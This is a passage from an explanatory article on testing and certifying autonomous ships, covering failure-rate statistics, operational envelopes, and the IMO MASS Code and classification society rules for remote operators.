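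Encounter counts and simulated failure rates can both be wrong. Engineers who count encounters from AIS records will miss boats without transponders. The simulated failure rate depends on how well the simulator imitates the sensors, and a simulator that gives the planning software every vessel's true position can't show when the sensors would miss one.

### When to trust the test results

Automatic scoring needs fixed thresholds for the vague terms in the COLREGs, and those thresholds may allow a manoeuvre that an experienced navigator would reject. Vasanthan and colleagues therefore want human testers to stay closely involved. The testers would configure and monitor the process, examine the overall results, spot-check individual runs and try extra scenarios based on past accidents or known weaknesses. In doing so, they would learn the system's limits and form a view of how far to trust it.

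This gives the tester a problem much like the operator's. Suppose the evaluator passes 100,000 runs, and a tester reviews 200 of them at random and agrees with every verdict. By the same formula, up to 1,500 of the passes (1.5 per cent) could still be wrong. The tester might find more errors by choosing runs in which the ships passed unusually close, but could then no longer use the result to estimate how often the evaluator is wrong overall. A long series of correct verdicts may also make the tester less watchful, as it does with operators.

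Vasanthan and colleagues argue that testers of autonomous systems inherit some of the navigator's responsibility and need better methods and tools to meet it. Outside testers often have to judge the system by its behaviour alone, without seeing how it works. The paper is a perspective piece, so it has no data on how many faults testers catch or whether their trust is well calibrated.

Software updates also make reliability harder to establish. Vasanthan and colleagues point out that the European rules on marine equipment do not explicitly require new software tests after a change, and that a system that keeps learning may drift from the behaviour that testers approved.

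Trials at sea can show whether the simulator was realistic, for example by comparing how far away the real and simulated cameras detect a small boat in rain. They can't establish a low failure rate by themselves, since 50 encounters without a failure still leave an upper bound of about 6 per cent on that rate. Vasanthan and colleagues consider real-life testing potentially infeasible because of its cost and complexity. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) nevertheless calls for some, recommending simulation before a full-scale test but not as a replacement for one. It also calls for remote operators to take part in realistic validation before a ship gets its certificates. A ship may start work during the tests under a provisional certificate, for a limited period and in a limited area.

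Even a precise failure rate would not settle what rate is good enough. The Code's standard is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, but it gives no figure. Vasanthan and colleagues explain that human navigators' performance is hard to measure, so there is no clear baseline. An operator deciding whether to take over needs a similar comparison, because a ship that fails in 20 per cent of foggy encounters may still do better than a person ashore looking at the same poor picture.

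### The edge of the envelope

Test results apply only to conditions like those in the tests. IMO therefore wants each autonomous ship to have an operational envelope, which describes what the ship can do and the limits within which it can operate safely. The envelope covers the area of operation, weather, traffic, communications and the division of tasks between people and software. Each system on the ship has its own operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it works as intended.

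An envelope might require visibility of at least 2 nautical miles, waves below 2.5 metres and no more than eight vessels within 6 miles. If one system leaves its design domain but the ship as a whole can continue safely, the Code calls this a degraded state. If the ship leaves its envelope, it should enter a fallback state that the designers have planned and tested, such as holding position, and contingency plans cover anything worse.

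Unlike a confidence figure, which concerns one particular output, a warning that the ship is near the edge of its envelope concerns whether the evidence behind the ship's approval still applies. Suppose visibility is 2.3 miles and falling by 0.2 miles every ten minutes. The display could show the measured visibility, the 2-mile limit and the 15 minutes left before visibility reaches it. The operator could check the reading against a camera or a weather report and prepare to take over. The system's confidence in a starboard turn might stay at 95 per cent as the fog closed in, because it would reflect only the vessels that the system had detected.

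The envelope is still a rough guide to trust. Risk probably rises gradually as visibility falls, so an operator who trusts the ship fully at 2.1 miles and not at all at 1.9 is poorly calibrated on both sides of the limit. Using the envelope also depends on the ship measuring the conditions correctly. If the ship has detected five vessels but missed a group of six fishing boats, it is over its traffic limit, but the display will show it well within that limit.

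Liam Talbot, who co-chairs a group on autonomous ships at IMarEST, a professional institute for marine engineers and scientists, considers this possibly the most complex part of the Code. In IMarEST's *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*, he asks which measurements should define the boundary, how a ship can detect that it is approaching the boundary, and what evidence would show that the fallback is safe. These questions will be harder to answer for a harbour tug among crewed traffic than for a coastal survey vessel. The effect of such warnings on operators' trust is unknown, because the maritime experiments on transparency and confidence did not test them. The closest evidence is the driving experiment in which people who had learned a system's limitations reacted faster when it failed to act.

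### What the MASS Code asks for

The Code took effect on 1 July 2026 and is non-mandatory. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026). IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller ships as far as practicable, but passenger ferries and many of the survey craft already in use fall outside its main scope. Most of its provisions set goals and leave the technical solution to the designer. The table lists the provisions that matter most to a remote operator.

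| Subject | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| Responsibility | Exactly one human master is responsible for the ship at any time, even when it operates autonomously. The master may work ashore unless there are people on board. |
| Remote operations centre | The centre needs a certificate for each ship it operates. Its operators must be at least as well qualified as international rules require of seafarers, with extra training in remote operation. |
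| Information | Operators should receive accurate, timely, sufficient and unambiguous information. They should know the state of the data link and who has control. |
| Alerts | Alerts should explain enough for the operator to understand the consequences and choose a response. They should cover a fallback state, and any critical system that has left its design domain or is about to. |
| Intervention | The means of overriding the navigation system should be simple, immediate and independent of that system. |

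Under the Code, operators should always be able and prepared to take over "without risk to the outcome of the task". That is demanding, given how little time an operator busy with another ship had in the fishing-boat example. The Code calls for "ample time" to establish situation awareness but specifies neither a number of seconds nor a maximum number of ships per operator. However, it recognises that adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require reassessing the assumptions behind the approval.

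The Code does not require the display to show a reason for each manoeuvre. The closest provision is a principle that software should be "transparent and explainable" for all decision-making processes. Its stated purpose is that relevant personnel understand the technology, how its developers built it and how it operates. An owner might achieve this through documents and training. Under other provisions, the navigation system's analysis should be accessible "as necessary" and the cause of an alert should be available on request. A designer could meet these with a short rationale beside the chart or a page that the operator has to open.

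The Code doesn't require a confidence figure either. Operators should be able to verify the accuracy of the system's output at any time, but the means the Code mentions is an indicator of task status. The ship has to follow the collision regulations, but the display doesn't have to show which rule applies or whether a manoeuvre complies. The Code is more specific about warnings at the edge of a design domain than about any of these three kinds of information.

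### Classification rules

Classification societies turn such goals into requirements that a surveyor can check. ABS's *Requirements for Autonomous and Remote Control Functions* (2024) apply to ships in its class with permanently installed autonomous functions. They define reliability as the ability to perform a required function "under given conditions for a given time interval", so a failure rate would need to include the conditions it applies to.

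ABS distinguishes three levels of supervision: continuous, at set intervals, or only when the system or the type of operation requires it. The level of supervision and the consequences of a failure help determine the function's risk category. For software based on data, the owner submits the model's evaluation results, the conditions in which it can operate, and a plan for monitoring it in service and deciding when to retrain it. ABS also reviews changes to an approved system, which partly addresses the problem of updates.

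The general section of these requirements does not require a display of reasons, confidence or rule compliance, although ABS has separate rules for the operator's station. An owner could still use the test evidence in training by telling operators how often the system failed in each kind of encounter.

DNV has its own class notations for autonomous ships, which distinguish remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy and full autonomy. Its guideline has the same aim as the Code, which is to make navigation at least as safe as on a conventional ship with navigators on board.

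### Towards a mandatory code

IMO plans to gather experience with the voluntary Code before making it binding. Its safety committee's agenda for December 2026 included setting up a working group to design this experience-building phase. Work on the mandatory version should begin in 2028. IMO expects to adopt it by 1 July 2030, and it would enter into force on 1 January 2032 through a new chapter of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety. IMO's road map allows for a later date if the mandatory code is not mature enough.

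The road map includes a common template for collecting data, a shared repository and a series of summary reports. The shared data could supply some of the evidence that no single operator can gather. Twenty ships with 600 encounters each a year would produce 36,000 encounters in three years. If all the ships ran the same software and none of those encounters ended in failure, the failure rate would be below about 1 in 12,000.

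To support such a calculation, the template would have to record successful encounters as well as failures, along with the conditions, the software version and whether the operator took over. The Code's rule on data logging is too weak for this purpose. The data must be detailed enough to reconstruct the system's decisions, but owners need to keep it for only 30 days, and the ship in the first example would have about 60 encounters in that time.
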